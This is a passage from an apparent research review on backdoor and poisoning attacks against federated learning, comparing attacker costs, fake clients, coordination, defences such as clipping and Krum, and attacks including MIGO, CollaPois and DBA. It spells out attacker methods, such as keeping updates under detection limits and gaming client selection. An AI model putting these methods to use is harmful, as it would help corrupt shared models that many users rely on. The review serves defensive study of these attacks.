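On an undefended server, model replacement can work with a single malicious update, so 100 are more than it needs. At the ceiling, an attacker would almost certainly get at least one phone into the first 100 rounds. If the server clips updates strictly, each update can move the model only a little, and sending a malicious update every ten rounds would make up one in 10,000 updates. The data poisoner at the higher ceiling would send ten times as many malicious updates.

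The calculation treats every phone as equally likely to be available, but attackers can make their own phones available more often. According to *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024), they can keep their devices always plugged in and on wi-fi, so the devices are ready when few honest clients are. If honest phones were available a quarter of the time and the attacker's phones all the time, the attacker would have four times the usual share of picks, and the chance that a round includes a compromised phone would rise from 9.5% to about 33%. Wan and colleagues add that a wireless federation is more likely to pick clients with fast processors and good connections, so an attacker could also get picked more often by placing devices close to the base station.

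### When the more expensive client is cheaper

Let $n_D$ be the number of clients that data poisoning needs and $c_D$ the price of poisoning the data on one of them. Let $n_M$ and $c_M$ be the same quantities for model poisoning. Leaving out shared costs and detection for now, model poisoning is cheaper when $c_M n_M < c_D n_D$, which gives

$$\frac{c_M}{c_D} < \frac{n_D}{n_M}$$

The attacker should pay to control local training only if the price per client times the number of clients needed is lower than it is for data poisoning.

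The model-replacement experiments give a ratio of 20 for photographs and either 50 or 250 for word prediction, depending on which of the paper's two accounts is right. No source gives a price for poisoning the data on one client, but the rule can be turned round to find the price below which data poisoning wins:

| Measured comparison | Ratio $n_D/n_M$ | Break-even price if full control costs $25 a client | If it costs $100 |
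|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: 20% of clients against 1% | 20 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Word prediction: 400 clients against 8 | 50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Word prediction: 2.5% of clients against 0.01% | 250 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

The $100 column uses another estimate of the price of a compromised client, from the work on fake clients below. In the last row, a data poisoner would have to corrupt each phone's text for less than ten cents to compete with an attacker who compromises phones at $25 each. Paying people to type the text would probably cost more than that. Posting it on public sites that many clients collect from might cost less, and the outsider in the instruction-tuning study is in a position to do this.

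Shared costs can change the answer. If model poisoning requires an extra fixed sum $F$ for engineers, it is cheaper only when

$$\frac{c_M}{c_D} < \frac{n_D}{n_M} - \frac{F}{c_D\, n_M}$$

This example uses the word-prediction shares of 0.01% for model poisoning and 2.5% for data poisoning, $25 phones, and an invented engineering bill of $200,000. In a federation of one million clients, the model poisoner needs 100 phones, which cost $2,500. Adding the engineering bill raises the break-even price for data poisoning from $0.10 to $8.10 per client. In a federation of one billion, the model poisoner needs 100,000 phones, and the same bill raises the break-even price only to about $0.11. This assumes that the shares stay the same as the federation grows, which nobody has tested.

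Defences affect the result most, and the ratios above come from servers without any. The DarkFed tests by Li and colleagues suggest that model replacement needs between 1% and 20% of clients when the server clips updates. If it needed 5%, and data poisoning still needed 20%, as it did for photographs, the ratio would be 4. If model replacement also needed 20%, the ratio would be 1, and attackers would have no reason to seek the extra control it requires. Clipping might also raise the number of clients that data poisoning needs, but the ratios above don't include a measurement of that.

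Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker can scale up an update without damaging the model. In the original model-replacement tests, scaling had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found a significant effect and conclude that a practical attacker should never use scaling. Without it, the attack would probably lose most of its advantage over data poisoning in the number of clients needed.

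The ratio also depends on the target success rate. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, success rose much faster than the share of poisoned clients. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate therefore does not need proportionally fewer clients, so a ratio measured at 50% success may not hold at 90%.

Even the attack that needs fewer clients may be out of reach. Among the measured requirements, only model replacement for word prediction falls within the ceilings of Shejwalkar and colleagues, and it needed 0.01% of clients, exactly its ceiling. For the same task, data poisoning needed 2.5% (or 0.5%) of clients, which is 25 (or 5) times its ceiling. For photographs, both attacks needed at least 100 times their ceilings, although that test had only 100 clients, so the smallest possible share was 1%.

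### Adding attackers or splitting the trigger

Wan and colleagues rate the coordinated trigger as medium in cost and high in success rate. The best-known version is the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020. Four clients each train on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four small bars of pixels, and the finished model responds to all four pieces together. Xie and colleagues reported that this worked better than one client using the whole trigger.

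Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, object that the comparison changes two things at once, because the distributed attack also has more attackers. They reviewed 19 studies of such attacks and found none that compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole one. To separate the two effects, they define the attacker's budget as five quantities:

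- the number of clients the attacker controls
- the number of malicious updates that those clients submit
- the number of poisoned training examples behind the updates
- the total weight of the updates in the server's average
- the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples

This budget counts what the attacker uses inside the federation, not money. Two attacks with the same number of clients can have very different budgets if the server picks one attacker's clients more often. A fair comparison has to match either the number of updates or the number of trigger pixels, since splitting a trigger over the same examples leaves fewer trigger pixels in each.

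The team then planned 875 paired runs, in which the attacks being compared had the same clients, data and order of client selection. Twenty of the 510 runs in the main experiment did not finish. There were 100 clients, with ten in each round, and the attacker controlled one, four or 14 of them. In the main experiment the malicious clients did not enlarge their updates, but for photographs they trained for six passes, while honest clients trained for two.

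| Comparison | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One attacker against four or 14, all using the whole trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 points, higher in every run |
| Whole trigger against split trigger, same attackers, equal tuning | −16.5 to +18.5 points |
| One attacker who sends four enlarged updates against four who send one each | Within 6.1 points |

Adding attackers always helped. Splitting the trigger helped in some layouts and hurt in others, and it did not get more malicious updates past the server's filters. On the photograph task, for example, FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on the server's own clean data, admitted 58% of the malicious updates with a split trigger and 64% with a whole one. So the extra success the survey attributes to the coordinated trigger comes mainly from controlling more clients.

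The last row of the table matters most for cost because it suggests that the attacker's expense depends on the number of malicious updates, and that it makes little difference which client sends them. A hospital that takes part in every round can send all of them itself, but the owner of one phone in a billion has to buy more phones to be selected more often.

The experiments cover only small pixel triggers on image classifiers, with five random repetitions of each setting, and the team added many of the tests after seeing the main results. Four attackers among 100 clients is 4%, which is 40 times the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning. The study shows that more attackers help at that scale, but not how much an extra thousand compromised phones would help in a federation of a billion.

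### Paying for coordination

Some attacks need several malicious clients in the same round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues calculate that when the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, the attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. If the server always picks ten different clients, 69 are enough. Many experiments avoid this requirement by putting a fixed number of attackers into every round, as the first DBA experiments on images did in their repeated attacks. This assumes a level of participation that would be very hard to get under random selection.

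The same team puts the chance that an attack can run for five rounds in a row at 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round. That is the chance of one particular client being picked all five times. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients would have at least one picked in each of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time, so an attack that can use any of the attacker's clients is much easier to sustain than one that depends on a specific client.

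Communication between the clients adds to what the attacker needs. Lian and colleagues distinguish a one-time agreement, such as which client trains on which piece of the trigger, from an exchange of information in every round. The exchange needs a private channel and clients that take part at the same time. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) notes that many untargeted attacks need about 20% of clients, which is 200,000 devices in a federation of a million. A command server has to coordinate them while phones join and leave unpredictably. Firewalls may detect the traffic, and losing the command server can end the attack.

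The proposed malware acts independently on each device, without contacting the others. The attacker therefore doesn't have to coordinate the devices, but still has to infect them. The proposed attack is untargeted, but the approach suits a simple backdoor at least as well, because the malware can carry the trigger and the attacker's label from the start.

Model replacement overshoots if two or more malicious clients are selected for the same round and don't coordinate. In the billion-phone example, with 100,000 compromised phones, two or more of them would be selected in only about 0.5% of rounds.

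Coordination can also reduce the number of malicious clients an attacker needs. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) proposes an attack in which all the malicious clients start with a copy of the same backdoored model, and each sends an update that pulls the global model towards it. Their updates reinforce one another, whereas updates from clients that poison their own varied data pull in different directions. The paper derives a minimum number of clients for the worst case, but it counts a round as successful if the global model moves closer to the backdoored one, which is much easier to achieve than a working backdoor. The attacker has to distribute the shared model only once, so this form of coordination requires little communication.

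### Fake clients

An attacker may not have to compromise anyone's device. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) describes an untargeted attack by fake clients, which are copies of the app running in free Android emulators. One computer can run many of them, and the attacker fully controls each one without having to get past anyone's antivirus software.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compare the price of clients that hold real data with the price of fake clients. They assume that control of a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera, costs $1, and that 1% of such devices already run the target app and hold real data. Sellers generally don't know which devices these are, so an attacker who wants 100 clients with real data must buy 10,000 devices, at $100 per useful client. An attacker who uses fake clients can install the app on any of the devices and pays $1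 for each.

They also tested a hybrid attack, in which the attacker gets real data from a few compromised clients, trains an image generator on it and gives the generated images to fake clients. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 1,000 genuine clients and malicious clients making up 20% of the federation. The server took the median of the updates for each parameter instead of the average. The attack was untargeted, so lower accuracy means more damage, and random guessing would score 10%.

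| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49% |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.71% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |

Five compromised clients and many fake ones did nearly as much damage as 200 compromised clients, for a fortieth of the price. The ranking depends on the assumptions that a hijacked device costs $1 and that 1% of hijacked devices have the app. If half had the app, 200 compromised clients would cost only $400.

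In this price model, the other $99 per client pays for real data. A backdoor attacker may not need real data, because DarkFed planted trigger patterns using unrelated images or noise. A fully controlled client would then cost about $1, or less with emulators, which may be cheaper than poisoning a genuine user's data. An attacker who wanted a semantic backdoor would still have to collect suitable pictures.

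Fake clients also make the federation larger, so the attacker needs more of them than the percentage suggests. To make up a share $f$ of a federation with $H$ honest clients, the attacker must add

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\,H$$

fake ones. A share of 20% requires one fake client for every four honest ones. For a federation of a thousand cameras that is 250 devices, but for a billion phones it is 250 million.

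Mozaffari and colleagues say that protections in applications such as Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri prevent attackers from injecting fake clients on a large scale, but that applications built on third-party code may be vulnerable. Mouri and colleagues likewise expect that systems that verify their clients could catch fakes. If an app accepted only genuine phones, the attacker would have to buy them, and 250 million at $25 each would cost $6.25 billion.

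## Whether the assumed knowledge is realistic

The attacks described so far ran in simulations, where the researchers decided how many clients the attacker controlled and how often they took part. Real attackers work under tighter limits, and some people conclude that deployed systems face little risk from backdoors. The argument has three premises:

1. An effective backdoor needs a strong attacker, who reads the global model and controls training on the compromised clients.
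2. A strong attacker can hold only a tiny share of the clients, because breaking into devices is expensive.
3. A tiny share of clients cannot plant a backdoor if the server runs even a cheap defence, such as norm clipping.

Shejwalkar and colleagues come closest to making this case. They estimated that an attacker could in practice compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, and found that defences that need little computation kept the damage small at those levels. But they studied untargeted attacks, so each premise of the case needs separate evidence for backdoors.

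### Backdoors from poisoned data alone

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks in their benchmark against the same 17 defences and averaged the results. The most successful was BadNets, the simplest backdoor attack, in which malicious clients add a fixed trigger to some of their images and change the labels. The table gives the attack success rate and then ordinary accuracy, in per cent:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
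|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 73.3 / 94.2 | 74.2 / 69.7 |
| Distributed trigger | Data and size of the update | 39.6 / 93.3 | 63.3 / 69.3 |
| Edge-case | Data and local training | 59.7 / 84.5 | 40.5 / 66.2 |
| Model replacement | Data, local training and size of the update | 58.4 / 69.9 | 57.3 / 63.4 |
| Neurotoxin | Data and which parameters change | 52.2 / 82.9 | 25.5 / 69.0 |
| No attack | Nothing | – / 95.1 | – / 71.2 |

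BadNets beat model replacement by 15 points on digits and 17 on photographs, and barely affected ordinary accuracy. Model replacement lowered accuracy on digits by 25 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. The more elaborate attacks have settings that the attacker must adjust for each dataset and training method, and poor choices weaken the backdoor or stop the model from learning. In the original experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model replacement did far better than data poisoning. Control of local training may therefore be much less useful to an attacker who doesn't know the federation well enough to tune the attack.

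These results contradict the premise that only a strong attacker can plant a backdoor, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Every client took part in every round. In the runs with several passes of local training, four of the 20 clients were malicious, and they poisoned about a third of each batch of images. That 20% share of malicious clients is 200 times the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning.

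Some newer attacks need less knowledge of the server but just as much control of the client's local training. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule or anything about honest clients' data and models. An ordinary backdoor attack trains the model to connect a trigger with a label. SPA instead trains it to represent a triggered image internally much as it represents genuine images of the target class, so that its usual classification process produces the wrong label. The malicious client also compares its model with a frozen copy of the global model, to preserve normal behaviour, and searches the global model for a trigger that already pushes images towards the target class.

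Other assumptions about knowledge are hard to defend for any federation of phones. Some attacks, mostly untargeted ones, require the attacker to see honest clients' updates before sending its own. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 study of federated learning in practice, point out that such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and could miss the server's deadline. The deadline also affects attacks that need heavy computation. Dao and colleagues give the example of IBA, whose malicious clients keep training a trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, however long that takes.

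### Attackers who can exceed the ceiling

The 0.01% ceiling applies to an outsider who has to break into phones, not to a federation of organisations. An attacker who controls one hospital in a federation of twenty controls 5% of the participants, which is 500 times the ceiling.

Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, simulated a federation of this size, with 1,024 photographs per client and four of the 20 clients malicious for 300 rounds. Two kinds of backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with no defence running. Control of four hospitals out of twenty is a demanding assumption, though an attacker might gain it through a shared software supplier. The evidence that a single malicious organisation could succeed is mixed. One client in 20 was enough for Fenaux and colleagues, whose attacker saw every honest update, but one in ten achieved little in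 the *FedGraph* tests on language models.

Insiders avoid most of the cost of a break-in. A hospital's computer administrator already has strong access, and the contract that deters the hospital from sabotage does less to deter an employee acting against the hospital's wishes. A developer who could slip code into an app's training program might reach every phone that installs the next version, without paying to compromise phones one by one. However, that developer might also be able to reach the server, so experiments with malicious clients and an honest server are weak evidence about this case.

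In an open federation, which anyone can join, an attacker can add cheap fake clients, so there is no ceiling on how many clients the attacker controls. The ceiling is therefore most credible for a very large federation of phones that verifies each device and app. It is a poor guide to the risk in open projects or in federations of hospitals or banks.

### Backdoors from very few clients

Neves's attack, called MIGO, is the best test of how small a share can be. It builds up the backdoor through many small updates, in four steps:

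1. The malicious client trains on 512 examples, 60% of them correctly labelled and 40% backdoored.
2. After each batch, it checks how far its model has moved from the global model and, if the distance exceeds a limit, pulls the model back.
3. Before sending the model, it pulls it within a second, usually smaller, limit, so that the update is about as large as an honest one.
4. Against defences that compare updates, it adjusts the second limit each round to follow the size of honest updates.

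The experiments used three kinds of backdoor, none of which needs an artificial trigger. In-distribution backdoors mislabel a common class, such as by labeling dogs as trucks. The edge-case backdoor again labels Southwest planes as trucks. Out-of-distribution backdoors assign a label to something that honest clients never see. Neves removed all the dogs from the honest clients' data, and the attacker taught the model to label dogs as cats.

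In the most restricted test, the attacker controlled one of 1,000 clients, and the server picked ten per round. The malicious client took part in about 15 of the 1,000 attack rounds. The backdoors' success rate jumped each time, then fell slightly in the rounds without that client. By the end, the three backdoors had success rates between 79% and 97%.

That test used no defence, and the attack began after honest training had largely converged. The client was also selected somewhat more often than the roughly ten times expected from random selection. In each round it joined, its update had a tenth of the total weight, compared with a thousandth in a round of 1,000 phones.

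Neves tested ten defences separately, with three malicious clients among the ten in every round. MIGO planted all three backdoors against every defence, with peak success rates from 72% to 100%. To average three malicious clients per round under random selection, an attacker would need 30% of the federation, and even then about 38% of rounds would have fewer than three. The attacker also knew the defences. For example, it set its own limit equal to the server's against clipping.

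The method for following honest updates needs knowledge that few attackers would have. With a server learning rate of 1, the change in the global model from one round to the next is the average of that round's updates, so the attacker uses its size,

$$\|w_t - w_{t-1}\|$$

to estimate how large honest updates are. It also compares this change with the one before, which requires the global models from three consecutive rounds. A hospital would have them. An attacker with 1% of 1,000 phones, in rounds of ten, would have a phone in about 10% of rounds and in three consecutive rounds less than 0.1% of the time. The technique that helps MIGO past the filters is therefore rarely available to the attacker in the 0.1% test.

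The out-of-distribution success rates need to be compared with the rates without a backdoor. A model trained on no dog images often classifies dogs as cats even when there is no attack. In several cases the success rate was already above 60% when the attack began. Under FLShield, a defence that has clients evaluate one another's updates, model replacement failed to plant any backdoor, yet the model still classified about 70% of dogs as cats. MIGO's peak of 93% in the same test is therefore a much smaller gain than it seems.

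One result in the comparison with older attacks favours the attacker because it shows that a single filtering failure can be enough. FreqFed, which filters updates by their frequency patterns, rejected every update from the model-replacement clients in 299 of 300 rounds. In the remaining round it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected every honest one, and the enlarged updates nearly replaced the global model.

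CollaPois, the shared-model attack in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, has the largest simulations of the low-share attacks. The attacker trains the shared model, $X$, on data pooled from the compromised clients. Whenever the server picks a malicious client, it sends

$$\Delta w = \psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where $\psi$ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the experiments, that makes the updates look less alike. The client does no training of its own during the rounds, so the attack is cheap to run.

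The tests used 5,600 clients for sentiment analysis and 3,400 for handwriting, and the server picked 1% of them per round. With 0.5% of clients compromised (28 and 17 respectively), the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients, even against robust training methods. The designers measured clients separately because an average can hide severe harm to a few. That is a sensible way to assess fairness, but the figure describes only the worst-affected clients.

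The team also derives a minimum share of compromised clients. If $|C|$ of the $N$ clients are compromised, it requires

$$\frac{|C|}{N} \ge \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle, in radians, between an honest update and the combined malicious ones, and $a$ and $b$ are the limits of $\psi$. With limits of 0.9 and 1, a share of 0.5% satisfies the formula only if $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ is at least 1.99. If the angles vary little, their average must be about 81 degrees, so honest updates are almost at right angles to the malicious ones and hardly oppose them. At slightly larger angles the bound vanishes, because the formula counts any movement towards $X$ as a success.

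SPA and DOPA assume an attacker who controls only one client. Zhu and colleagues report that SPA's backdoor still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, while conventional ones typically faded after 100 to 200. Their threat model fixes the number of malicious clients but not their share, and one client is 1% of a federation of 100 but 0.0001% of a federation of a million. SPA also searches for triggers that already mislead the global model, so its success rates, like IBA's, need to be checked on a clean model.

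| Attack | Clients in total / per round | Malicious clients | When they took part | Defence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIGO, smallest share | 1,000 / 10 | 1 (0.1%) | About 15 of 1,000 rounds | None | 79% to 97% at the end |
| MIGO against defences | 1,000 / 10 | 3 per round | All 300 rounds | Ten, tested separately | 72% to 100% at the peak |
| CollaPois | 5,600 or 3,400 / 1% | 28 or 17 (0.5%) | When picked at random | Robust training | Over 70% on 15% of honest clients |
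| DOPA | 100 / 10 | 1 (1%) | About 5 of 50 rounds | None | 100% |

CollaPois comes closest to testing the whole argument, since it combines random selection, thousands of clients and a defence. But its share of compromised clients, 0.5%, is still 50 times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning, and MIGO's 0.1% is ten times the ceiling. A simulation with 1,000 clients cannot test a share smaller than 0.1%, which is a single client.

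### Random selection and cheap defences

Dao and colleagues designed *BackFed* partly to remove the advantage attackers get from forced participation. The attackers are picked at random and make up 10% of all clients. They have 300 rounds to attack, starting after the model has converged, and they don't know the aggregation rule. The CIFAR-10 experiments use 100 clients with ten per round, and the FEMNIST handwriting experiments use 3,550 with 30 per round.

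The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack, first for photographs and then for handwriting. In the first row, all the malicious clients take part in a single round and enlarge their updates.

| Attack | No defence | Norm clipping | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, one round, enlarged updates | 99.4 / 87.6 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 75.8 / 0.6 |
| Fixed pattern, repeated | 58.2 / 65.2 | 48.9 / 66.9 | 5.1 / 0.2 |
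| Distributed trigger, repeated | 37.8 / 0.2 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 0.1 |
| Edge-case, repeated | 46.6 / 91.6 | 46.8 / 93.8 | 32.5 / 96.5 |
| A3FL, fitted trigger, repeated | 96.9 / 60.1 | 90.0 / 64.7 | 31.9 / 3.4 |
| IBA, fitted trigger, repeated | 100 / 97.6 | 100 / 98.0 | 100 / 100 |

Clipping completely stopped the attacker who relied on one large update. It did little against attackers who kept sending updates of normal size, and in most of those rows the attacker used only poisoned data or a fitted trigger. Whether a simple defence like clipping is enough therefore depends on how often the attacker's clients take part. When 10% of clients were malicious, about 65% of the photograph rounds included at least one of them. At the upper limit for model poisoning, with 1,000 phones per round, fewer than one round in ten would.

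Krum did much better against the repeated attacks, but failed on photographs when the malicious clients all took part at once. Their enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum tends to select updates that are close to others. Krum also lowered ordinary accuracy on handwriting from 74.8% to 68.2%, while clipping lowered it only to 73.3%.

Random selection weakened the distributed trigger the most. The trigger regained much of its strength when Dao and colleagues made the attackers take part together, as in the original experiments. They also found an error in the published A3FL code that let poisoned images take pixel values they consider impossible. Correcting the error significantly weakened the attack.

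Chen and colleagues also pick clients at random, with 100 clients, ten per round, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and plain averaging. They run every attack under an ideal condition, in which clients have similar data, devices and connections, and a practical one, in which these vary and some updates never arrive. The measure of success is the average over the last tenth of the $T$ rounds,

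$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{0.1\,T}\sum_{t=0.9T}^{T}\text{ASR}_t$$

together with how much the rate fluctuates over those rounds. An attack that peaks once and collapses scores badly.

Several attacks scored almost perfectly on many datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended on the dataset. On hospital discharge records, edge-case backdoors stayed effective, while the distributed trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin scored much lower. On shopping records, the distributed trigger scored well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still did well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding malicious clients did not reliably make the attacks more effective.

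Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a real threat but that idealised tests exaggerate it. They attribute the gap partly to random selection. According to their appendix, however, the server picks clients the same way in both conditions, and only the variety among clients differs. The comparison therefore shows that uneven data and unreliable devices can weaken backdoors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Model replacement's poor results are unsurprising, since the threat model forbids the enlarged updates that give the attack most of its power. The study tested no defences, so it doesn't show whether simple ones are enough.

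### From untargeted attacks to backdoors

Parts of the reassuring result by Shejwalkar and colleagues apply directly to backdoor attacks. The ceilings depend little on the attacker's goal, and clipping limits the size of a malicious update regardless of its purpose.

Honest training counteracts a backdoor on rare inputs much less than an untargeted attack, which has to make the model worse at the task every honest client is training it to do. MIGO's results show how much the choice of inputs matters. With 1% of clients malicious and no defence, all three photograph backdoors exceeded 90% success during the attack. After 600 honest rounds, the in-distribution backdoor had fallen to 33%, because many honest clients had correctly labelled dogs, while the edge-case backdoor, which used rare inputs, was still at 91%. But on Reddit text, even an edge-case backdoor that had reached 100% was gone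 within 100 rounds.

The training method may matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared training in which clients take one gradient step per round with training in which they make several passes over their data, as deployed systems usually do. With several passes, untargeted attacks were weaker but most backdoors were stronger. For example, when photographs were spread unevenly among clients, the model's accuracy under an untargeted attack was 29% with single steps and 55% with several passes, while the success rate of the BadNets backdoor rose from 74% to 79%. They suggest that longer local training lets the attacker embed the backdoor gradually without damaging the main task. The runs also differed in length, so this evidence is suggestive, but an operator cannot assume that a training method that weakens one kind of attack also weakens the other.

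The original result therefore supports the claim that large phone federations are hard to attack, mainly because an attacker would need so many clients. It is weaker support for the claim that clipping would stop a backdoor if an attacker did get enough clients, and the repeated attacks in *BackFed* are evidence against that claim.

### What is known about deployed systems

The argument also assumes that the server runs a defence that takes little computation. Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms, seven of which offer no named protection against poisoning. IBM's platform includes Krum, and Alibaba's includes Krum and a related rule, Bulyan. The list covers features of software packages, two of which are only simulators, so it doesn't show which defences any particular operator has switched on. However, many of the platforms support differential privacy, which can involve clipping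 and would offer some protection against backdoors even where the operator chose it for privacy.

Neves, Dao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use simulated clients, and none reports a backdoor in a deployed federation. The closest any of these works comes to a real case is the accident that gave Neves the idea for out-of-distribution backdoors. A Tesla hit a camel on a highway, possibly because the car's software, which nobody had attacked, had never learned to recognise camels.

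The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that none exists, because operators are unlikely to notice a backdoor and might prefer not to publish one they found.
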